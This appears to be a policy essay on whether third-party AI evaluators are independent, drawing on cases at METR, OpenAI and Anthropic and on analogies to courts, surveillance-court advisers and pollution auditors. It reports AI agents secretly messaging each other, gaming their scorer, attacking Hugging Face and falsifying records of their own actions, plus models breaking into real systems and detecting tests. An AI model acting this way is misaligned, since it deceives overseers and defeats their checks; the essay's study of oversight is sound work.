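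Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't call its finances independent while accepting tokens, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. This is partly right, since METR uses tokens for its own research and engineering and would have to find money for that work if the companies stopped supplying them. But credit that METR uses up in testing a company's model doesn't make METR richer, and somebody has to pay for the test.

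Gyges also notes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organization that METR later split off from. METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but concedes there is no proof.

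Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the same pattern across much of the field, in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. He asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is a fair test of appearances, but a donor's interests are harder to infer than a client's. A donor with a stake in Anthropic gains if the company looks safe, but the same donor may also give to METR out of fear of AI and may welcome an alarming report. Neither critic shows that a donor tried to change a finding. The link to Anthropic still deserves disclosure, because on the FDA's drug committees the experts who leaned toward a company were those with ties only to that company.

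Ownership is a more direct tie. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, but Goodfire also has reasons to get along with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

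### Jobs and friendships

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people move between evaluators, government institutes and AI companies. Bak-Coleman has mapped many of the connections but doesn't claim the map is complete, and a map can't show what share of evaluators' staff have such connections. The evidence on careers is therefore a handful of cases that he and others have noticed.

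The cases vary in seriousness. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. A consultant who had contributed to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o later coauthored an evaluation of the same model for Transluce. While METR was assessing Anthropic this fall, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company.

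How a past job at the company will bias an evaluator is hard to predict. Former employees know where to look for problems, and some leave because they disapprove of what the company is doing. A possible future job creates a clearer conflict of interest, since an evaluator who annoys the company could lose the chance of being hired. Securities arbitrators who hoped brokerage firms would pick them again had much the same conflict.

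METR itself disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. METR also filled in a checklist that a group of evaluators had written as a standard for independence. But the checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so METR's answer was still "No." Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

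METR's own conflict-of-interest policy has a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would in this case, although nothing public suggests that the job talks changed any of METR's findings. The small-field argument is also weak here, because although evaluators may have to hire former AI company employees, they can keep someone off an assessment of a company that might be about to hire them.

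Friendships are harder to handle, because removing one person from the team may not be enough. Gyges quotes a METR report that acknowledges "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and mentions that METR works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that the relationships of the accountant's managers would matter too. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, so it could run out of eligible staff if it applied the accountants' rule strictly.

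### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If these ties made METR lenient, its reviews of Anthropic should be lenient. But in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The METR team's best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.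 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had also read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and without the review they would have had no way to know.

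In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a related gap between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

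An evaluator that did whatever Anthropic wanted would not have published these reviews. A milder bias is harder to rule out. In both fall reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low, which was the conclusion Anthropic most needed, but criticized the reasoning and the threshold. METR may have accepted that conclusion because it was true, but a slightly lenient reviewer would have written something similar, and no equally well-informed team without such ties has reviewed the same evidence.

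METR's involvement also helped uncover an incident before METR had found anything itself. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed in July three incidents in which the models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Having to prepare evidence for an outside reviewer can improve a company's own work, even if the reviewer is on friendly terms with the company.

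### Investigating OpenAI by invitation

The OpenAI incident began in July 2026 with a test of whether AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of these agents began looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

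Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with help from other AI agents, which were often unreliable. They found that the agents under investigation had learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

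None of this flattered OpenAI, so the published findings are some evidence that the investigators were independent. The investigation's limited scope is more worrying, because they did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI had been careless or was now safe.

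The strongest public evidence of influence is a footnote in that report. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in the future. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would have been different. The investigators already knew that their next invitation depended on a company's goodwill, so OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone. They also had a respectable motive, since the public may be worse off if companies stop inviting investigators.

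OpenAI could also use the investigation to support its own account. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the outside assessment informed its analysis. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. In a comment on a forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

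METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how quickly AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment's terms compare with those of two earlier pieces of work as follows.

| METR's work | What it could examine | What the company could remove | What the company did remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Any nonpublic information | Some details; METR reported no important gaps beyond those it noted |
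| Misalignment review, at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
| Research speedup, at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Any nonpublic information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the redactions in the last case were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they rested on redacted evidence. But the assessment with the deepest access at Anthropic also gave readers the least chance to check the reasoning. The public has to rely more on an evaluator's independence when only the evaluator can see the evidence.

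### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, which would extend this kind of access across the industry. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and several other chief executives supported the idea. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test would have missed the model most responsible for the incident, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

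*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research group GovAI, adds that the danger depends on how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, which outsiders can't learn by questioning a model. GovAI wants assessments to run continuously and evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Embedding evaluators in the company would certainly make them less dependent on it for information, but the company would still decide whether to invite them. Gyges thinks the comparison with banking fails for this reason. A bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access at any time.

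Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture comes closest to a generalist. It is unlikely to share METR's social circle, but businesses pay it to help them adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

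OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That protection is useful, but the rule still gives OpenAI some control over how much the public learns of what staff say, and hearing from staff is an embedded evaluator's main advantage over an outsider.

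Even a frank report may not change anything. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They classed 211 of the 1,120 findings as adverse and potentially hazardous, so evaluators evidently publish some bad news, although nobody can count the findings they withheld. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the study's test for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, but outsiders have no easy way to tell.

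### Which harms count?

An honest evaluator can still look for the wrong things. Specialist courts drifted when the same few people kept refining rules that no outsider tested, and AI evaluation shares some of these features. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group that wrote the independence standard with the narrow question about employment. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of the standard's 39 references were about AI and that around a third were to its authors' own work. He saw no engagement with the decades of research on conflicts of interest in other fields, much of it from medicine.

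In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Miranda Bogen and two coauthors warn that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. One of their examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, even though the harm it addressed, discrimination, is an ordinary one.

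Recent work inside AI companies concentrates on a few extreme dangers. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, though this list is not exhaustive. GovAI's priorities for embedded assessments are how a company monitors its own agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about models that covertly work against their developers. None of these areas includes a model giving a depressed teenager bad advice or ranking job applicants unfairly.

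This focus has a reasonable explanation. Researchers can study unfair rankings or bad advice with the public version of a product, but they need the company's permission to see how an unreleased agent behaves. If access is scarce, it makes sense to use it on questions that nobody can answer without it. Evaluators also do some work on everyday harms, such as Transluce's report on how models respond to people with mental health problems. Nobody has measured whether evaluators' focus has drifted over time, and the people who founded and funded these organizations may have cared most about catastrophes from the start.

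Evaluators don't seem to have answered CDT directly. The closest reply is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published three days later, which asks companies to bring in several organizations with different viewpoints and to cover a range of priority risks. The letter doesn't specify who decides which risks have priority. Bogen signed it in a personal capacity. Casper, a coauthor of GovAI's paper, also signed it, so some of the evaluators' sharpest critics belong to the same small circle. Members of that circle clearly can disagree, but even Casper's study of ignored findings relied on the companies' own safety frameworks to define hazards.

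The companies have a similar influence over how much evidence is enough. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same *Risk Report* (2026) in which it assessed its models. METR can object that a model may have crossed a threshold, as it did in November, but Anthropic decides where the threshold is. METR also accepted that misalignment risk was low, while finding the evidence far from adequate to rule misalignment out. This is coherent as a best guess, but whether a best guess is good enough to keep developing more powerful models depends on how much risk the public should bear, and skill at testing models doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

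AI evaluation researchers have noticed that their field's standards of proof are low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries. A harsher critic argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluations make sense only if regulations require companies to act on the results, and that work on evaluations diverts effort from passing such regulations. Illinois and the EU have since made some outside scrutiny a legal requirement, which weakens the objection. But Casper and his colleagues found only one case in which policymakers had taken binding action because of an adverse finding.

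## How can generalists check specialists whose knowledge they lack?

A panel of generalists can decide how much risk the public should bear, but specialists have to tell it how large the risk is. If the panel accepts whatever the specialists report, it adds little to the review. Courts have several ways to deal with this problem, and most of them change what the experts have to do instead of training judges as scientists.

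### Separating facts from judgment

The legal scholar Rai (2002), in *Specialized Trial Courts*, proposed dividing the work in patent cases between specialists and generalists. In her view, the science in these cases is usually harder than the law. To decide whether an invention was obvious, for example, a court has to find out what engineers in the field already knew. Rai wanted a specialist trial court to settle such facts and an appeals court with a broader outlook to develop the law. Capture or a narrow outlook does less harm at trial than on appeal, because a mistaken finding about one invention usually affects only that case, while a mistaken rule affects every later case.

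The American system was close to the reverse. A generalist trial judge typically held a patent trial only once every six to eight years, and the Federal Circuit's patent specialists often decided the facts again on appeal. But these appeals judges specialized in patent law, and only four of the eleven active judges had technical training. In two studies that Rai cites, they rejected the trial judge's reading of the patent's scope in 33 and 44 percent of appeals.

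Rai's worst example is a 1990 case about a patent on a data-entry method. The trial judge found that the patent revealed too little for a programmer to write the software without undue experimentation, and expert witnesses had testified that more detail would have saved time. The Federal Circuit reversed, and its judges then seemed to treat the result as a general rule that software patents need to disclose very little, however complex the program. AI reviewers could make a similar mistake if one model's failure to help with a weapon led them to test the next less thoroughly.

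The United States never adopted Rai's full proposal, but in 2011 Congress set up a ten-year pilot program that let judges in at least six district courts volunteer for patent cases. *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (Kesan and Ball, 2011) compared trial judges with different amounts of patent experience and found a "real but moderate" case for a specialist trial court.

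In AI review, a panel that defers to specialists on facts may unknowingly let them make its judgments too, because the two are hard to separate. "The model gives no meaningful help to an amateur" sounds factual, but "meaningful" depends on a decision about how much help is too much. The panel can reduce this risk by asking specialists for a measured effect and a margin of error instead of a verdict.

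### Choosing an expert

Generalists are poor judges of technical evidence. In a survey of state trial judges that Rai cites, only 5 percent clearly understood what makes a scientific claim falsifiable, and 4 percent clearly understood error rates. An expert's confidence is little help, because confident experts can easily be wrong. Comparing the experts' credentials is not much better, because a judge who sides with the more distinguished witness decides a scientific question without examining the science.

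Rai thinks judges can still use credentials to choose a neutral expert, who then examines the evidence. The answer will at least rest on someone's understanding of the subject.

American judges can appoint their own expert in two ways. A technical adviser works privately with the judge, and the parties can't question the advice, so judges tend to limit advisers to explaining the basic science. A court-appointed expert witness has to share any findings with both sides and answer their questions, which makes it safer for the judge to ask the witness which side is right. An AI review panel would do better with the second arrangement, because a private adviser with an undisclosed tie to the company could mislead the panel without anyone noticing.

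Judges seldom use either. In one survey, only 20 percent of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert. According to *Judging Patents*, judges rely far more often on experts hired by the parties and have to sort out the conflicting accounts themselves, so there is little evidence on how well neutral experts work. Rai also warns that in a heated dispute, everyone who knows enough to help may already have taken a side. This is a serious problem in a field as small as AI evaluation. A panel could partly avoid it by looking outside the field, since a virologist or statistician with no connection to AI companies can check much of a biology test.

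### One specialist among generalists

A panel can let one of its members become an expert instead of hiring one. In *The Myth of the Generalist Judge*, Cheng examined who wrote federal appeals court opinions from 1995 to 2005 and found that a significant number of judges specialized informally. Trial Ad Notes' *Federal Appellate Judges Specialize* (2008) explains the measure with an example. A judge who sits with two colleagues on 30 unanimous employment discrimination cases would write about 10 of the opinions if they shared the work evenly, so a judge who writes 20 is probably specializing.

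Cheng thinks informal specialization by judges provides much of the expertise of a specialized court without many of its drawbacks. The other judges on the panel hear the same arguments, and the specialist needs at least one of them to agree with her. Other panels decide similar cases without her. But these checks work only if her colleagues think for themselves, and counting opinions can't show whether they do. Among the judges Curry and Miller studied, the informal antitrust specialists were also the ones whose votes depended most on ideology.

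The practice is more worrying in a court that is already specialized. *Can There Be Too Much Specialization?* (Wasserman and Slack, 2021) studied Federal Circuit opinions from 2004 to 2018 and found that the court's judges regularly specialized even further. The paper argues that this makes patent law more likely to reflect a few judges' personal preferences and may have contributed to several of the court's most criticized rulings.

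An AI evaluator with a few dozen employees could have the same problem if one person always designed its biology tests. Rotating people through subjects would help, but would somewhat reduce their expertise. Cheng (2008) notes in *Opinion Specialization* that many state courts have turned to either specialization or rotation.

A board committee or audit panel with one AI specialist is more like Cheng's generalist courts. As in the earlier model of panel error, mixing generalists with a specialist helps only if the generalists form their own estimates before hearing the specialist's.

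### Adding an opponent

In 2015, after the Snowden leak, Congress created a panel of part-time outside lawyers with security clearances so that the surveillance court's judges could hear outside arguments. The judges must appoint one of these lawyers when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find the appointment inappropriate.

The judges have used these advisers sparingly. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* counts 19 appointments from 2015 through 2020, including none in 2017 and nine in 2018. The court received about 7,300 applications over those six years. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments in 2024. Most applications concern individual targets and raise no new legal question, so the low rate doesn't prove that judges were avoiding advisers.

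Some of the judges' reasons for not appointing advisers are less reassuring. In one of the first cases under the new law, a judge conceded that the question was significant and probably new, but appointed nobody because he thought the answer was obvious. A judge who has heard only the government's side is in a poor position to know whether the answer is obvious. One of the original advisers, the defense lawyer John Cline, resigned in December 2017 without being assigned a single case.

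The advisers have had limited influence. Patel and Koreh (2022), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, call the record "mixed at best." They found that the judges mostly rejected the advisers' legal arguments and required the government to make changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that it had broken the rules. But the judges had to answer the arguments, and the public could later read some of those answers. Chin interviewed six current and former advisers and also found a limited effect on privacy, but the advisers had not caused the substantial delays in intelligence collection that opponents of the reform had feared.

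An opposing adviser can also influence a case without taking part in it. According to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), the government dropped the three requests rather than let an adviser review them. The number of appointments therefore understates the advisers' influence. A withdrawal leaves the legal question open, so the government could try again later.

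Chin's account suggests several reasons why the advisers have not achieved more. Three of the first five had worked for the Justice Department, which brings the applications. The advisers see only part of the record, and the law does not require them to argue for privacy. They also deal mainly with legal questions, although the worst errors may be factual. Four judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found "so many basic and fundamental errors" in the applications. The case raised no new legal question, so the law did not call for an adviser.

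Mistakes in AI review are also likely to be factual. An opponent who could only comment on the company's report would miss many of them, so the opponent needs access to the model and time to run other tests. For surveillance, Chin similarly recommends a permanent advocate who would oppose the government in court and check applications after judges approve them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has moved a little in this direction. Its *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now includes several technologists. Since 2024, judges must normally appoint an adviser for the yearly review of Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. According to ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, the court appointed advisers during its 2025 review. But Section 702 lapsed in June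 2026, and collection continues only under a one-year approval from March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Unless Congress restores the law, there may be no further reviews for advisers to join.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Someone with no technical training can still check whether a report answers an objection, whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, and whether its standard has changed since last year. Judge Wood made a similar argument for generalist judges, who have to explain patent rulings in ordinary terms. An AI panel could go further by having a generalist member write the explanation and asking the specialists to correct it. If the generalist can't explain why a test result supports the company's conclusion, the panel probably isn't ready to rely on it.

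Written reasons help the public only if they are published. Congress required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government was almost two weeks late with a potentially damaging opinion. A month later, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The judges had apparently done their job, but the government they had criticized controlled publication. AI companies that can redact an evaluator's report have some of the same power.

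### Judging a debate between experts

AI researchers have tested how well non-experts can decide between experts who disagree. The tests are based on a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues that people can often recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered hard questions about a passage they were not allowed to read. In some trials, two people who had read it argued for different answers and showed the judge short quotations from it. In others, the judge heard from a single adviser, who argued for a randomly chosen answer. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

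Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Accuracy also rose as both debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging for generalists, who might expect a more persuasive expert to be more likely to mislead them.

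Later work has tested debate under harder conditions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with human judges who held mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and the climate. Debate helped them assess claims more accurately than a single adviser did. The paper itself found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. This will help a judge when those beliefs are true, but it could make the models' shared mistakes harder to expose.

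In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), an AI overseer judged debates in which another model tried to mislead it. More capable overseers did better, while making the misleading model more capable helped it little. But the experiment assumed that the debaters opposed each other. Two evaluators who both hope to work with the same company may not, and may argue vigorously about details while leaving out the objection that would most upset the company.

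The judges in the reading-passage experiments also had an easier task than AI reviewers do. They lacked the text, but they could understand any sentence a debater quoted from it. A panel deciding whether testers elicited a model's full capabilities may not understand the evidence even when both sides show it everything. Even 88 percent accuracy means about one wrong answer in eight, which is too many when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

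### A release decision, step by step

An invented case shows how a panel might combine these methods. A company hires specialists to test whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They give 60 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half can use the model and half only the internet. Four of the 30 with the model succeed, as do three of the other 30. The specialists report "no significant effect," and the company asks a panel of a retired judge, an auditor and a public health official to approve the release.

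The panel asks a second team to criticize the test. The team objects that the test was too small and that the model refused many of the volunteers' questions, although determined users often find ways around refusals. The panel members don't need to know any virology to ask how large an effect the test could have missed. The answer is about 20 percentage points, so the model might have raised the success rate from 10 percent to nearly 30. The specialists were correct to report "no significant effect", but they couldn't tell from the test whether the model had helped.

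The panel then has both teams agree on a better test before anyone sees new results. This time the model doesn't refuse, and each group has 150 people. With the model, 27 people (18 percent) succeed, compared with 15 (10 percent) without it. Given the margin of error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 16 percentage points. Both teams accept these figures, but the first still recommends release and the second still opposes it. They now disagree mainly about how much risk is acceptable, and neither team has special authority on that question.

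| Question | Type | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers get the model to perform as well as it can? | Technical | AI specialists from both teams |
| Does the harmless task need the same skills as a weapon? | Technical | Biologists |
| How large an effect could the test have missed? | Technical | A statistician |
| Did the company test the model it plans to release? | Factual, mostly about records | An auditor |
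| How often would the safeguards fail after release? | Technical | AI specialists from both teams |
| How many people would try to make a weapon? | Factual, but very uncertain | Security analysts |
| Is the added danger acceptable, given the model's benefits? | Acceptable risk | The panel |
| If the answers remain uncertain, should the company have to wait? | Acceptable risk | The panel |

If the teams can't agree on whether the harmless task was a fair substitute, the panel can appoint a neutral biologist whom both teams may question. It should not simply choose the team with better credentials. Before it sees the results, the panel should also decide how much added danger it would accept, because afterward each team will argue for a limit that suits its numbers.

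Suppose the panel had set a limit of 5 points. The best estimate is 8, so the panel refuses to approve the model without safeguards and asks the second team to measure how often users can get past them. It publishes the limit and its reasons but leaves out details that would help someone make a weapon. A reader who thinks the limit is too high or too low can then object to the panel's judgment without repeating the experiment.

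### When the gap is too wide

All these methods assume that somebody can understand the evidence and explain it to the panel. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this assumption fails as AI systems become much more capable than the people overseeing them. He compares six forms of oversight, beginning with oversight of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software's maker keeps the method secret, but any trained statistician could check it if the company revealed it. But frontier models can detect a test and change their behavior, and Rost thinks even full access to a model's weights and training records would not solve this problem.

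Rost's evidence is limited. He rated all six cases himself, and he acknowledges that the most capable systems also had some of the weakest oversight institutions, so he can't tell whether capability or weak oversight caused the problems. Access still seems to help, as it did in the 2025 experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden aim. But researchers had planted that aim, and a more capable model might hide one better.

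Debate may partly make up for the knowledge a generalist lacks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates that debate would succeed about half the time when the system was 400 points stronger than its overseer on a chess-style rating scale. A chess player with that advantage is roughly a ten-to-one favorite. The other three kinds of oversight the paper studied would succeed about a tenth of the time.

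If no specialist can explain why a model is safe, a panel can still withhold approval, or approve only uses in which the model could do little damage. The panel doesn't need to understand the model to do this, but it relies on the specialists to admit that they don't understand it either. A second team with nothing to gain from the release is more likely to admit this.

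## Who should choose, pay and replace AI reviewers?

A second team also gains from a model's release if the company hired it and decides whether to rehire it. Most AI reviewers are in that position today. The best evidence on what happens when a company loses the power to choose its reviewers comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sends a report to the state regulator. These auditors were specialists with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. The regulator recertified them every two years and could decertify anyone who filed a false report. An audit firm also could not audit the same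 factory for more than three years in a row.

The system's rules were strict, but factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the other half, which they picked at random, the researchers made four changes:

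1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for matching the engineers' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

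The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, which showed how often auditors there misreported. For particulates, the fine solids in smoke, the auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80 percent.

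Differences in skill can't explain this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories the researchers assigned to them than at factories that hired them.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

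Accurate AI audits may likewise change little unless companies that fail them face consequences. Casper and his colleagues found few public responses even to evaluators' most serious findings.

The researchers can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered on its own, but they expect the changes to work best together. Higher fees alone would do little, because auditors could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. Spot checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won the next contract. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors.

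### What changed in financial auditing

The United States reformed financial auditing in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still let companies hire and pay their auditors, but it restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client. It also created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

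Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly. Congress instead required only the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A new firm depends more on what the client tells it while it is learning the client's books. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an auditor should stay for longer than a year. Changing only the partner is a compromise, because it removes the person most likely to have grown too friendly with the client but keeps the rest of the team's knowledge.

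Relying on rotation alone is risky. In Gujarat, audit firms had to leave a factory after three years, but a firm that had been lenient with one factory could use that reputation to win work from another.

A ban on consulting has a similar limit, because the auditor still wants to keep the audit fee. Studies of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, suggest that such fees can affect judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. They also cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the team that handled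 the business side of rating them.

Rotating AI evaluators would probably be worthwhile, even though a new evaluator would have to learn much of what METR picked up during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. Some of that knowledge would soon be out of date anyway. A lead evaluator could reasonably serve for two or three years, compared with five for an audit partner, and then hand over to a colleague who already knows the company's systems.

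Public inspection of the auditors would matter even if a few well-known firms did all the work. A large firm has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues note that in recent American experience, reputation has not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

### Proposals from AI researchers and evaluators

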